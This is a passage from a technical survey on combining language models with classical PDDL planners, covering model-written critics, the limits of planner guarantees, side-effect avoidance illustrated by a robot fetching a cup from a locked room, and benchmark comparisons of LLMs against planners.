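Kambhampati and colleagues concede much of this, including that a solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. But they argue that many real problems do not fit a solver's language. A language model can suggest a plan for almost anything, and the critics can include simulators, ordinary programs and people, so no single formal model has to cover the whole task. In their example, no solver can write arbitrary software, so programmers already have language models propose code and then test it.

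This is a good reply for tasks that have a test but no suitable solver. It does not justify using LLM-Modulo for Blocksworld or Logistics, which PDDL can express and classical planners already handle. The travel and calendar tasks fall in between. Gundawar and colleagues acknowledge that these problems can be stated as constraints, which a solver like CP-SAT accepts, but they compared LLM-Modulo only with other ways of prompting a language model. Their experiments show that critics help a language model, but not that the combination is better than a solver.

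### Critics written by a language model

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models can also help write the critics. In the first travel study, Gundawar and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the purpose of each critic, the format of the itineraries and a list of available functions, and had it write the code. They compared the results with the benchmark's existing critics and found that most needed only small corrections, such as fixes to syntax or function calls.

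This seems to reintroduce the language model's mistakes into the part of the system meant to catch them. But having a model write a checking program once is importantly different from having it judge every plan, because the program applies the same rule every time, and an expert can read, test and correct it before anyone relies on it. Reviewing the program is one of the jobs that people do once per domain in this design.

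The expert may miss a mistake. Gundawar and colleagues had correct critics to compare with, which would not normally be available. A compiler can detect a syntax error, but it can't detect that a budget critic fails to multiply the air fare by the number of travellers. Such a critic would approve over-budget trips for every family that used the system.

A faulty critic does more harm in a loop, because the loop keeps producing candidates until one passes. Suppose 4% of the model's plans are valid, and a critic accepts all of them and 5% of the invalid ones. Out of 1,000 independent candidates, it would accept 40 valid plans and 48 invalid ones, so more than half of the plans that reach the user would be invalid.

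## What a planner's guarantee does and does not cover

If a sound planner returns a plan, that plan is guaranteed to reach the stated goal in the stated model. Whether the plan is valid in this sense depends only on the two PDDL files, not on the real table, the robot or the user.

In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) wrote out the definition of a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker like Lean. They then wrote a validator and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the files are well formed and the plan meets the definition. They did this because VAL wrongly accepted some faulty plans and crashed on some correct ones. Small details can cause such errors. For example, Bylander's rule for computing the next state adds facts before deleting any, while Abdulaziz and Lammich's rule deletes first, so the two give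 different results for any action that adds and deletes the same fact. A proof can show that the program follows the definition, but not that the files describe the world correctly.

### Five further conditions

A valid plan leads to a good result in the world only if five more things are true:

1. The goal is faithful, so it includes everything the user wants from the task.
2. The preconditions and effects in the domain file are true of the real actions.
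3. The domain file represents every effect that matters to the user or to anyone else.
4. The initial state is correct.
5. The agent carries out the plan as written, and nothing else interferes.

In LLM+P, the language model is responsible for the first and fourth conditions and the human expert for the second and third. The fifth depends on the robot and its surroundings. Symbolic descriptions can miss details such as how firmly a robot has to grip, according to the 2025 paper on *PSALM-V*, a system that learns PDDL descriptions by acting in simulated environments. A valid plan can therefore include "pick up the cup" and still fail because the cup slips.

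The third condition is easy to overlook because a domain file can violate it even when every line in the file is true. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) point out that the same people used to write the model and the goal together, so the goal usually covered whatever the model could change. They expected writing the two together to become less common as programs learned models from data and generated goals from ordinary language. Users might then also expect the planner to fill in gaps with common sense, as a person would.

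### A cup behind a locked door

Suppose a robot has to bring a cup out of a locked room. The key is in a box next to the door. The robot can open the box, take the key and unlock the door, or it can force the door. The domain file has five actions:

```
(:action open-box
  :parameters ()
  :effect (box-open))

(:action take-key
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (box-open) (key-in-box))
  :effect (and (have-key) (not (key-in-box))))

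(:action unlock-door
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (have-key)
  :effect (door-open))

(:action force-door
  :parameters ()
  :effect (door-open))

(:action fetch-cup
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (door-open) (cup-inside))
  :effect (and (cup-outside) (not (cup-inside))))
```

At the start, the key is in the box and the cup is inside the room. The goal is `(cup-outside)`. Two plans reach it without unnecessary steps:

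| Plan | Actions | Length |
|---|---|---|
| With the key | open box, take key, unlock door, fetch cup | 4 |
| By force | force door, fetch cup | 2 |

An optimal planner returns the second plan, and the robot breaks the door. A planner that doesn't guarantee the shortest plan would probably do the same, because the heuristic that ignores deleted facts estimates two remaining steps at the start, one after forcing the door, and still two after opening the box.

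The guarantee holds here, since the cup ends up outside. The file also correctly lists an open door as the effect of forcing it. But it gives `unlock-door` and `force-door` the same effect, and forcing the door needs no key, so fetching the key only makes the plan longer.

### Four ways to protect the door

The designer could delete `force-door`, raise its cost, add a condition to the goal, or represent the damage by adding a fact `(door-intact)` that is true at the start and that `force-door` makes false.

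| Remedy | Result if the designer knows about the damage | Result if nobody modelled the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `force-door` | the robot uses the key | works only if someone has another reason to delete the action |
| Raise the cost of `force-door` | the robot uses the key if the cost is high enough | works only if someone has another reason to raise the cost |
| Add `(door-intact)` to the goal | the robot uses the key, provided that `force-door` makes the fact false | the fact doesn't exist, or stays true when the door breaks |
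| Represent the damage | the robot still forces the door, because the goal mentions only the cup | this is the step that nobody took |

Deleting the action is the simplest remedy, but it also rules out force when force would be justified. If the key is missing and someone inside needs help, the planner will find no plan for getting in.

Raising the cost of forcing the door leaves that action available to the planner. If every other action costs 1 and forcing the door costs c, the plan with the key costs 4 and the forced plan costs c + 1, so the plan with the key has the lower cost only if c is greater than 3. If fetching the key took ten more actions, c would have to be greater than 13. The planner also has to minimise cost, and some planners, such as LAMA, don't guarantee the lowest-cost plan.

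Adding `(door-intact)` to the goal works only together with the fourth remedy. If the designer forgets to have `force-door` make that fact false, the door stays intact in the model however often the robot breaks it. Requiring instead that the robot have the key at the end can also fail, because the robot can open the box, take the key, force the door anyway and fetch the cup. That plan takes four actions, the same number as using the key properly.

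A goal also constrains only the final state. If the robot can repair doors, it can meet the goal in three actions by forcing the door, fetching the cup and repairing the door. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies planning with a condition that must stay false throughout the plan. With "the door is broken" as that condition, the plan would have to use the key.

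All of this assumes the designer knows which action causes the damage. Suppose opening the key box sets off an alarm, but the domain file omits this effect. The remedies that make the robot use the key would then also make it set off the alarm. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein consider incomplete models inevitable in open environments and note that such effects are hard to identify at design time.

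### Planning that avoids side effects

Planning researchers have long looked for more general remedies. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. The paper proposes two kinds of standing instruction. Under `dont-disturb`, a condition that holds at the start must still hold after every action, and this requirement takes priority over the user's goal. Under `restore`, the condition only has to hold again when the plan ends, and the user's goal takes priority.

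Before adding an action to the plan, the planner checks the action's effects against each `dont-disturb` instruction. If deleting a file would violate one, the planner may be able to avoid the conflict, for instance by copying the file to tape first. Otherwise it must find another action. In the locked-door example, `dont-disturb` on `(door-intact)` would make the planner use the key, or refuse the request if there was no key. `restore` on `(key-in-box)` would make the robot put the key back in the box.

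The tests themselves are fast, but someone still has to write the list of things to protect. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, remove that requirement by starting from the facts already in the model. By their simplest definition, a side effect is any fact that is different at the end of the plan from what it was at the start, unless the goal requires the change. They then turn the search for a plan with the fewest side effects into an ordinary planning problem with costs:

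1. The original actions stay available and cost nothing.
2. Once the goal holds, the planner can perform a new action, `end`, after which the original actions are no longer available.
3. For every fact outside the goal, the planner must then perform a checking action. It is free if the fact has its original value and costs 1 if the fact has changed.

The total cost equals the number of side effects, so any planner that minimises cost will find a plan with as few as possible.

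Even with the damage represented, this method would still break the door in the example, because that plan changes fewer facts. Besides the goal, forcing the door changes three facts: the door is open, the door is no longer intact, and the cup is no longer inside. Using the key changes five: the box is open, the key is out of the box, the robot has the key, the door is open, and the cup is no longer inside.

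The result would be different if the domain file also had actions for locking the door, returning the key and closing the box. The robot could then use the key and put everything back, leaving only one side effect, that the cup is no longer inside. That plan has seven actions, but the original actions add nothing to the total the planner minimizes. The designer could also make damage to the door count for more than three ordinary changes, but would have to know in advance that the door matters.

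#### Effects on others

A count of changed facts doesn't distinguish a broken door from an open box. Klassen and colleagues therefore also consider what other agents can still do after the plan is carried out. A plan has a *goal side effect* on another agent if it leaves that agent unable to reach a goal they could have reached before. For example, forcing the door, unlike using the key, has this effect on a resident with a spare key who wants to lock the room that evening. Avoiding *policy side effects* is a stricter requirement, because a plan has one if the other agent's existing way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if another way remains.

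To find plans with the fewest goal side effects, the planner first reaches its own goal and saves a copy of the resulting state. It then tries to reach each of the other agents' listed goals from that state, returning to the saved copy between attempts. Each goal it gives up on adds a penalty to the plan. The designer can weight the goals, for example by how likely each one is.

In one test domain, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses. Animals cannot cross the oil, so the direct route cuts a beaver and a raccoon off from all three of their goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and with the method for goal side effects, it leaves only one of those goals out of reach.

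Klassen and colleagues tested twelve problems but did not report every measure for every method. Two of the problems repeat another problem with irrelevant objects added, and the table gives totals for the other ten.

| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Other agents' plans blocked, of 52 | Other agents' goals out of reach, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond ordinary planning | 77 | 40 | 6 |
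| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked plans | – | 11 | – |
| Goals out of reach | – | – | 1 |

Minimising changed facts helped others only a little. In the truck problem, it reduced the changed facts from 17 to 13, but the animals still could not reach any of their goals. In one floor-painting problem, it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable.

The methods designed to protect other agents did better, but they took much longer. Ordinary planning took at most half a second per problem. Planning with the new costs took about 5 to 97 seconds on the same ten problems, not counting the time needed to convert them. The experiments were also small and used handwritten lists of other agents' goals.

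These methods can protect only what the model represents. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the model must represent, for example, whether a vase is broken. If it doesn't, breaking the vase changes nothing in the model and incurs no penalty. The same is true of the alarm in the key box.

A person may still notice what the model leaves out. In their paper on learned models, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise discuss an approach in which the planner produces several plans and the user picks one. A user who knows about the alarm could reject the plan that opens the box, even though the planner's model omits the alarm. Klassen et al. add that the human effort this requires may not always be available.

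### What determinism and full observability exclude

The fourth and fifth conditions, a correct initial state and undisturbed execution, reflect the simplifying assumptions of classical planning. In the locked-door example, these assumptions mean that the key's location is known, the lock never jams, and no colleague takes the cup while the robot is opening the box.

Basic PDDL treats omitted facts as false, so it cannot represent a fact as unknown. If the robot doesn't know whether the key is in the box, a language model writing the problem file still has to include `(key-in-box)` or leave it out.

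*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making this choice. In the main test, an agent must fetch a coin from a known room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms are connected. An aggressive formalizer guesses the missing connections, writes them into the problem file as facts and has the planner find a route all the way to the coin. A conservative formalizer writes only what the agent has observed and has the planner find a route to an unexplored room. Both revise the file after new observations or a failed move.

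The table shows the averages over 100 problems for three language models.

| Model | Strategy | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | aggressive | 100% | 2.89 | 3.90 |
| | conservative | 100% | 0.29 | 4.91 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | aggressive | 99% | 3.11 | 4.20 |
| | conservative | 99% | 1.59 | 5.84 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | aggressive | 75% | 2.88 | 4.46 |
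| | conservative | 76% | 0.32 | 4.68 |

Wrong guesses about connections caused most of the aggressive failures. With Gemini 3 Flash, they accounted for 2.38 of the 2.89 failed attempts. The planner's routes were valid for the building described in those problem files, but the description was wrong. DeepSeek-Flash's conservative failures usually happened because the model didn't update the agent's position in the problem file, so the planner started from the wrong room.

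The researchers also gave the aggressive formalizers statistics about the buildings, for example that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of them. This reduced failures, but the models often wrote likely connections into the file as facts. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes reasserted a likely connection after observing that it was absent. The statistics were accurate, so the study doesn't show how much harm inaccurate ones would do.

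The conservative strategy did not always help. In a second environment, where the agent moves household objects between rooms, DeepSeek-Flash failed more than ten times per problem with either strategy. The study ran in simulators, where the agent can simply try again after a failed move. Huang and colleagues recommend the conservative strategy when mistakes have serious consequences or can't be undone, as in a laboratory procedure, but they have not tested this outside the simulators.

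Other planners relax the classical assumptions. A conformant planner looks for one plan that works whatever the unknown facts are, and a contingent planner produces a plan that branches on what the agent observes. For the locked door, a contingent plan could be to open the box, then use the key if it is there or ask the porter if it isn't. Such planners still need a complete model of the possibilities. If the key might also be in the porter's car and the model doesn't include that case, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

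### When the planner reports that no plan exists

"No plan exists" is also a claim about the planning model. If the designer deletes the action `force-door` and the language model leaves out the fact `(key-in-box)`, a complete planner will report that the robot cannot get the cup. This is correct for the planning model, but a person standing in front of the box could see that it is wrong about the world. The planner's answer can mean that the task is impossible, that a fact or an action is missing, or that the designer has ruled out the only way to do it.

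A planner's report that no plan exists is harder to check than a plan, because VAL checks plans step by step and a bare report contains no steps. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz tested a state-of-the-art planner that searches for plans of a given length by translating the problem into a logical formula. Using their own verified translation as a reference, they found that the planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed.

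### When the language model rewords the plan

In LLM+P, the language model translates the finished plan into English, but the planner's guarantee doesn't cover the translation. Abdulaziz and Lammich define a plan as a list of action names with their objects, so their validator can check `force-door` followed by `fetch-cup` but not an English description of those actions.

The language model might summarise this plan as "I'll open the door and get the cup." That is true, but a user who approves it will probably expect the robot to use the key. A program that prints a fixed sentence for each action, such as "force the door", would avoid the problem but read less fluently. A poor summary misleads only the user if the robot executes the formal plan, but it also changes what happens if a person or another program follows the English version.

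## Language models that now plan without a planner

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that on average only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 wrote on its own were executable and reached the goal. Because of results like this, LLM+P leaves the search to a planner, and LLM-Modulo treats the model's plans only as proposals.

By early 2025, language models had improved but still solved far fewer planning problems than classical planners. Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models the PDDL files for 93 competition problems in five domains in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* The best two, OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each solved 63.4% of the problems, while the planner Fast Downward solved all but two. The models did fairly well at stacking blocks and running elevators but poorly in Barman and in a domain where robots tidy a house.

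### 360 new tasks in eight domains

A year later, Corrêa and colleagues found that the best language models matched the best planners. They took eight domains from a 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. The tasks are also much larger than those in most earlier studies. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench.

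Each model received the two PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not run a planner. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Besides LAMA, they included DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition.

The table shows how many of the 45 tasks each system solved. For the language models, the numbers in brackets show how many they solved when all names in the tasks were replaced by random strings.

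| Domain | Task | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange blocks | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 (12) | 34 (31) |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 (33) | 44 (40) |
| Floortile | paint a pattern on floor tiles | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 (3) | 25 (18) |
| Miconic | take passengers to their floors | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 (28) | 36 (35) |
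| Rovers | collect samples and images on a planet | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 (10) | 16 (15) |
| Sokoban | push boxes to marked squares | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 (7) | 15 (14) |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 (38) | 45 (44) |
| Transport | deliver packages by truck | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 (21) | 30 (34) |
| Total | | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 (152) | 245 (231) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, and GPT-5 solved one more than LAMA. Among older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 solved none of the same tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so most of the improvement came with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained specifically for problems that require reasoning.

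The ranking depends on which domains are in the test. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead Gemini 3.1 Pro by 211 to 201. Someone who knew which of the three planners to use for each domain would have solved 253 tasks in total, more than any single system.

Planners still lead clearly in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban. In Rovers, LAMA solved more than twice as many tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all three domains, some of LAMA's plans have more than 800 steps, and a language model has to write out every step without a mistake. Plan length can't fully explain the gap, because Blocksworld plans are just as long and Gemini did better there. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner.

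### Do language models need meaningful names?

Obfuscation, which replaces the names in a planning problem with random ones, tests whether a model can plan from the rules alone. Training data includes a lot of text about stacking blocks, so the word "unstack" may be enough to prompt a suitable plan. If the action has a random name, the model has to infer what the action does from its preconditions and effects. GPT-4 had failed this kind of test almost completely.

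Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 of its 245 tasks, GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its tasks, and GPT-4.1 lost all 20. The names therefore still help, but the strongest model no longer depends on them.

Obfuscation hides the names in a domain but not its structure. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never identified the other four. It recognised Sokoban, for example, because something pushes boxes around a grid. Training data about the domains it identified may have improved its results there.

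Changing the names lowered Gemini's score about equally in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and the four it did not (from 141 to 134). This suggests that recognition does not explain most of its success, because the change would then have done more damage in the domains it did not recognise. However, Gemini needed much longer reasoning for the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or fragments of words).

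Other models may depend on names much more. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the fact names in Blocksworld and left the problems otherwise unchanged. The success rate of the language model they tested fell from 67.5% with no names replaced to 40% with all of them replaced. The problems were short, with optimal plans of at most 12 steps. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold.

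### Which reasons for using a planner remain

Some language models can now plan without a planner, but others are still too weak to do so. In the PlanBench tests by La Malfa and colleagues, translating problems into PDDL and using a planner raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 77% to 92% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 75% to 90%. Of the two newer models, GPT-5.4 also did better with the planner, but Gemini 3 Flash did not.

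Some planning researchers accept the new results but still oppose using language models as planners. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 can solve about as many tasks as LAMA, but object that it does worse with disguised names and needs vastly more computing power. They were responding to the 2025 version of the study by Corrêa and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results have since weakened the objection about names, but not the one about computing power.

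#### Cost

The planners in the comparison ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the 360 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than planners, even when they solve as many tasks. Katz and colleagues add that this work is wasted, because the model has to start again on the next problem in the same domain.

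#### Optimality

The 360 tasks required only a valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners retain a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table before building the required towers. This method is reliable but can take more steps than necessary.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, report more favourable results for Gemini 3 Pro. In their main Blocksworld test, the goal is a new tower of selected blocks, each of which starts in a different tower. The model can clear and move the selected blocks one by one, and the length of the shortest plan is

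2 × (number of blocks on top of selected blocks) + 2 × (number of selected blocks − 1)

With four selected blocks, each under three others, this gives 2 × 12 + 2 × 3 = 30 actions. Gemini found optimal plans for problems with more than 100 selected blocks, while LAMA began to fail or return longer plans at about 25. A planner that guarantees optimal plans solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

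The paper describes Gemini's successful plans as exactly optimal, but some of its figures don't fit that description. Gemini found a valid plan for about 58% of these problems and an optimal one for only 21%. When each tower contained two selected blocks, so that moving one could interfere with another, Gemini found optimal plans for 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

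Users usually can't tell whether a language model's plan is optimal. Bohnet and colleagues could because they chose problems with a simple formula for the shortest plan. An optimal planner guarantees that its plan is optimal even for problems without such a formula.

#### Completeness

Checking a language model's plans with VAL restores soundness but not completeness, so the user still can't rely on the model's answer that no plan exists.

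*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten unsolvable tasks in a benchmark of 50. The models tested were deliberately older ones without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly called a solvable task unsolvable once in 1,440 attempts.

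OpenAI's o3, a newer model, identified all ten impossible problems in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025). But it also sometimes labelled solvable problems impossible, so its answer did not prove that a problem had no solution. A complete planner proves this if it finishes its search without finding a plan.

#### A search that people can inspect

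A planner's developers can record which states it explored, what estimate it gave each one and why it discarded the alternatives. If the planner is deterministic, they can also rerun the search and get the same result.

Corrêa and colleagues used Gemini's written reasoning to identify its Blocksworld strategy and the domains it recognised. But Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not reflect the computation behind its answer, so they judged models only by the actions the models chose.

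### Language models that write part of the planner

A language model can also contribute to the search without planning each task itself. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had models write heuristics for a planner:

1. The language model reads the domain file, two example problems and sample heuristics for two other domains. It then writes a Python function that estimates how many actions a state is from the goal.
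2. The researchers send the same request 25 times and test all the functions on 99 practice problems. They keep the function that solves the most.
3. A planner uses this function for every new problem in the domain, without calling the language model again.

For the blocks world, such a function might count two actions for each block that still has to move and one for a block already in the hand. In the two-block problem, the estimate would start at four and fall to three, two and one as the planner follows the correct plan. This estimate is more accurate than that of the traditional heuristic, which ignores deleted facts.

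The practice problems were much smaller than the test problems. In Blocksworld, the practice problems had at most 29 blocks, while the test problems had up to 488. With heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1, a simple Python planner solved 373 of 720 test problems. The same planner solved 243 with the traditional heuristic and 120 without a heuristic. The 25 functions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote cost about 77 cents per domain.

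Most of the gain came from a few domains. DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 66 of 90 Blocksworld problems, compared with 24 for the traditional heuristic, but only 4 in Floortile, compared with 10. In Spanner, they solved 70, compared with 30. An agent in Spanner walks down a one-way corridor, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. The traditional heuristic treats the agent as if it were still at every place it has left, so a spanner left behind still counts as reachable. A heuristic written for this domain can take the one-way corridor into account.

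A poor heuristic can't make the planner's plans invalid, but it can make the search incomplete. Planners commonly discard states with an infinite estimate, so a function that wrongly returns infinity could make the planner miss the only solution. The prompt includes a reminder to return a finite number for every solvable state, but nothing guarantees that the function will do so.

#### Writing the rules of the search

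Katz and colleagues give the language model a larger role in Thought of Search. The model writes one function that lists the states reachable from a given state in a single action, and another that checks whether a state meets the goal. An ordinary search algorithm then uses these functions to find a plan. In AutoToS, an automated version, the model corrects its code using feedback from tests.

According to Katz and colleagues, the constant model calls in systems like Tree of Thoughts are so slow that designers have to restrict the search severely, which makes it incomplete. In Thought of Search, once the model has written the functions, the program can explore many states without calling it again.

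However, mistakes in these functions are more serious than mistakes in a heuristic. If the first function lets the hand pick up a covered block, the search can return plans that fail on the real table, as it would with a faulty domain file. A faulty goal test could make the search stop too early. Someone therefore has to check that the code matches the real task.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge other limits. In Thought of Search, people had to decide how to represent a state. AutoToS accepts each correction from the model without comparing it with alternatives, so it can end up with a poor version.

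*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) combines a heuristic written by a language model with a task description in Rust, a general-purpose programming language, so the planner can handle some problems that are difficult to express in PDDL. People can inspect, debug and test both the heuristic and the task description before using them.

### Language models that decide when to use a tool

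In another design, the language model decides what to do next and can call other programs, known as tools. Many such systems use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. The tools do not have to include a planner.

Jobs and colleagues built a Blocksworld simulation with MCP tools that let the model read the rules, see the current state, check a plan and move the blocks. They told o3 to write a plan, check it, correct any mistakes and then carry it out. They tested ten problems of each kind, once each:

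| Kind of problem | Success rate | Average number of plans tried | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move can put a block in its final place | 80% | 1.1 | $0.08 |
| Some blocks have to move out of the way first | 70% | 1.7 | $0.30 |
| Impossible | 100% | 1.8 | $0.08 |
| Larger blocks cannot go on smaller ones | 70% | 2.2 | $0.50 |
| Only the top two blocks of each stack are visible | 60% | 3.1 | $0.63 |

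The checking tool identified the first incorrect action and gave the reason it was wrong, much like a verifier in LLM-Modulo. But the simulation had no tool that searched for a plan, so o3 had to find every solution itself.

Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, let the model try out actions before it had a complete plan. Their tools list the applicable actions, simulate one and show the resulting state. The model can also return to the start or check a complete plan. It therefore performs a forward search, choosing which action to try while the simulator tracks the state.

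They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on 102 Blocksworld problems with 180 seconds for each:

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 | – |
| Haiku writes complete plans until one passes a check | 65 | 44,705 |
| Haiku tries actions in the simulator | 68 | 254,796 |

The simulator helped solve only three more problems and made each solution 5.7 times as expensive. Göbel and colleagues ran each method only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Fast Downward ran out of time on 15 problems. Each language model method solved some of these, and together they solved five, so a system that used both a planner and a model could have solved more than either alone.

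Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback the model received. The simulator confirmed that an action was possible but did not indicate whether it brought the goal closer. Haiku had to assess its own progress, and it stopped early on six problems because it judged them impossible. It solved four of those six when it wrote complete plans instead. Göbel and colleagues suggest that the feedback after each action include a planner's estimate of the remaining distance to the goal.

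Models also have to use the available tools. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let their agents inspect the current state at any time and ended a run at the first action whose preconditions did not hold. The instructions advised inspecting the state when unsure, but the agents did so before only 7% of their actions. The best agent solved 40% of the solvable tasks, compared with 78% for the best method in which a model wrote a complete plan first. Access to the tools cannot explain the gap, because an agent could always have written a complete plan first and then carried it out.

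Some agents do have access to a planner. Neto, Ahmed and colleagues connected an agent to external planners through MCP. Several people can work with the agent in a group chat to write PDDL files and run a planner on them. When using the planner is optional, its guarantees don't cover any plans the agent writes itself.

A separate program could instead send easy problems to the language model and hard ones to the planner. Debnath and colleagues found that a traditional heuristic predicts the length of the shortest plan well, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. But two problems with equally long plans can differ greatly in difficulty for a language model if only one uses familiar names. The choice of difficulty score therefore mattered less than adjusting the decision rule to the model's past successes and failures.

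## Where the choice of means takes place in each design

Most of these designs divide planning between a language model and at least one conventional program, and both influence what the agent does. Which of them does the means-end reasoning depends on what counts as doing it. A system could contain a written principle that it should take the means to its ends, or it could take them without having such a principle. Philosophers have discussed both possibilities for people, and early AI researchers designed programs of both kinds.

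### Is "take the means to your ends" a premise or a rule?

Suppose someone wants a cup from a locked room, believes that using the key will get it, and concludes that they should use the key. This conclusion relies on the principle that if you desire something and believe an action will bring it about, you ought to do that action. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, takes this wording from the philosopher James Dreier. According to Korsgaard (1997), in *The normativity of instrumental reason*, most philosophers find the principle uncontroversial but have said little about its basis.

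One could treat the principle as a third premise, next to the desire and the belief. A short dialogue from 1895, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, shows why this is not enough. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept an argument from Euclid:

- A: Two things that equal a third thing equal each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle each equal a third thing.
- Z: The two sides equal each other.

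The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, because it doesn't yet accept that Z must be true if A and B are. Achilles persuades it to accept that statement as a further premise, C. The Tortoise points out that it could accept A, B and C and still reject Z, unless it also accepts D, that Z must be true if A, B and C are. Each added premise requires another. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

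The usual lesson is that a reasoner has to follow at least one rule without having it as a premise. Likewise, a person can want the cup, believe that the key will get it, agree with Dreier's principle and still do nothing. Adding the premise "if all of this is true, use the key" would not help, since they could agree with that too and still not act. Dreier calls his version of this reasoning the Tortoise argument. Jollimore adds that a person need not acknowledge the principle, as long as they are motivated to act as it requires.

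Some philosophers doubt that the principle is a norm at all. *Against All Reason?* sets two criteria for such a norm, one of which is that people must be able to violate it, and finds no interpretation of the principle that meets both. A classical planner could not violate the principle in any case. It may run out of time, but if it works correctly, it cannot find a plan for its goal and then decide not to return that plan.

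### From McCarthy's axiom to the STRIPS search

John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) proposed a program, the advice taker, that would decide what to do by logical deduction. In the main example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to be at the airport. The premises include this goal, the locations of the desk, the car and the airport, and where one can walk or drive. Another premise is that if doing one thing and then another will achieve a goal, the program should do the first thing. From these premises, the program deduces `do(go(desk,car,walking))`, an instruction to walk from the desk to the car.

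When McCarthy presented the idea at a conference, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that this conclusion could not follow (*Discussion of the Paper*). For example, a taxi might be cheaper, or the traveller could cancel the flight. McCarthy replied that he meant the logic to be faultless even though nobody could guarantee the premises, and that he had simplified the example on purpose.

McCarthy was right that the instruction follows, because he designed one of his premises to produce it. But that premise applies to every plan that would work, so it cannot select one of them. If the program also knew about Bar-Hillel's taxi, it could deduce an instruction to call it in the same way, and the choice would depend on which proof the program found first.

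Deduction alone does not make McCarthy's program act. The program also needs a routine, separate from its premises, that carries out any instruction it deduces. If the routine were only another premise, the program would keep accumulating statements without acting, like the Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's dialogue.

Cordell Green later designed a system that needs no premise about wanting. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes how Green's system handles the problem of pushing a box to a certain place. The system tries to prove that a state exists in which the box is at that place. If it succeeds, it can read the required actions off the proof, so the means depend entirely on how it searches for a proof.

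Nilsson and Fikes considered Green's method very inefficient because it mixed the search for actions with the search for proofs about a single state. They also saw a drawback in its need for explicit statements about everything an action leaves unchanged, such as a box's position when the robot moves elsewhere. Researchers call this the frame problem.

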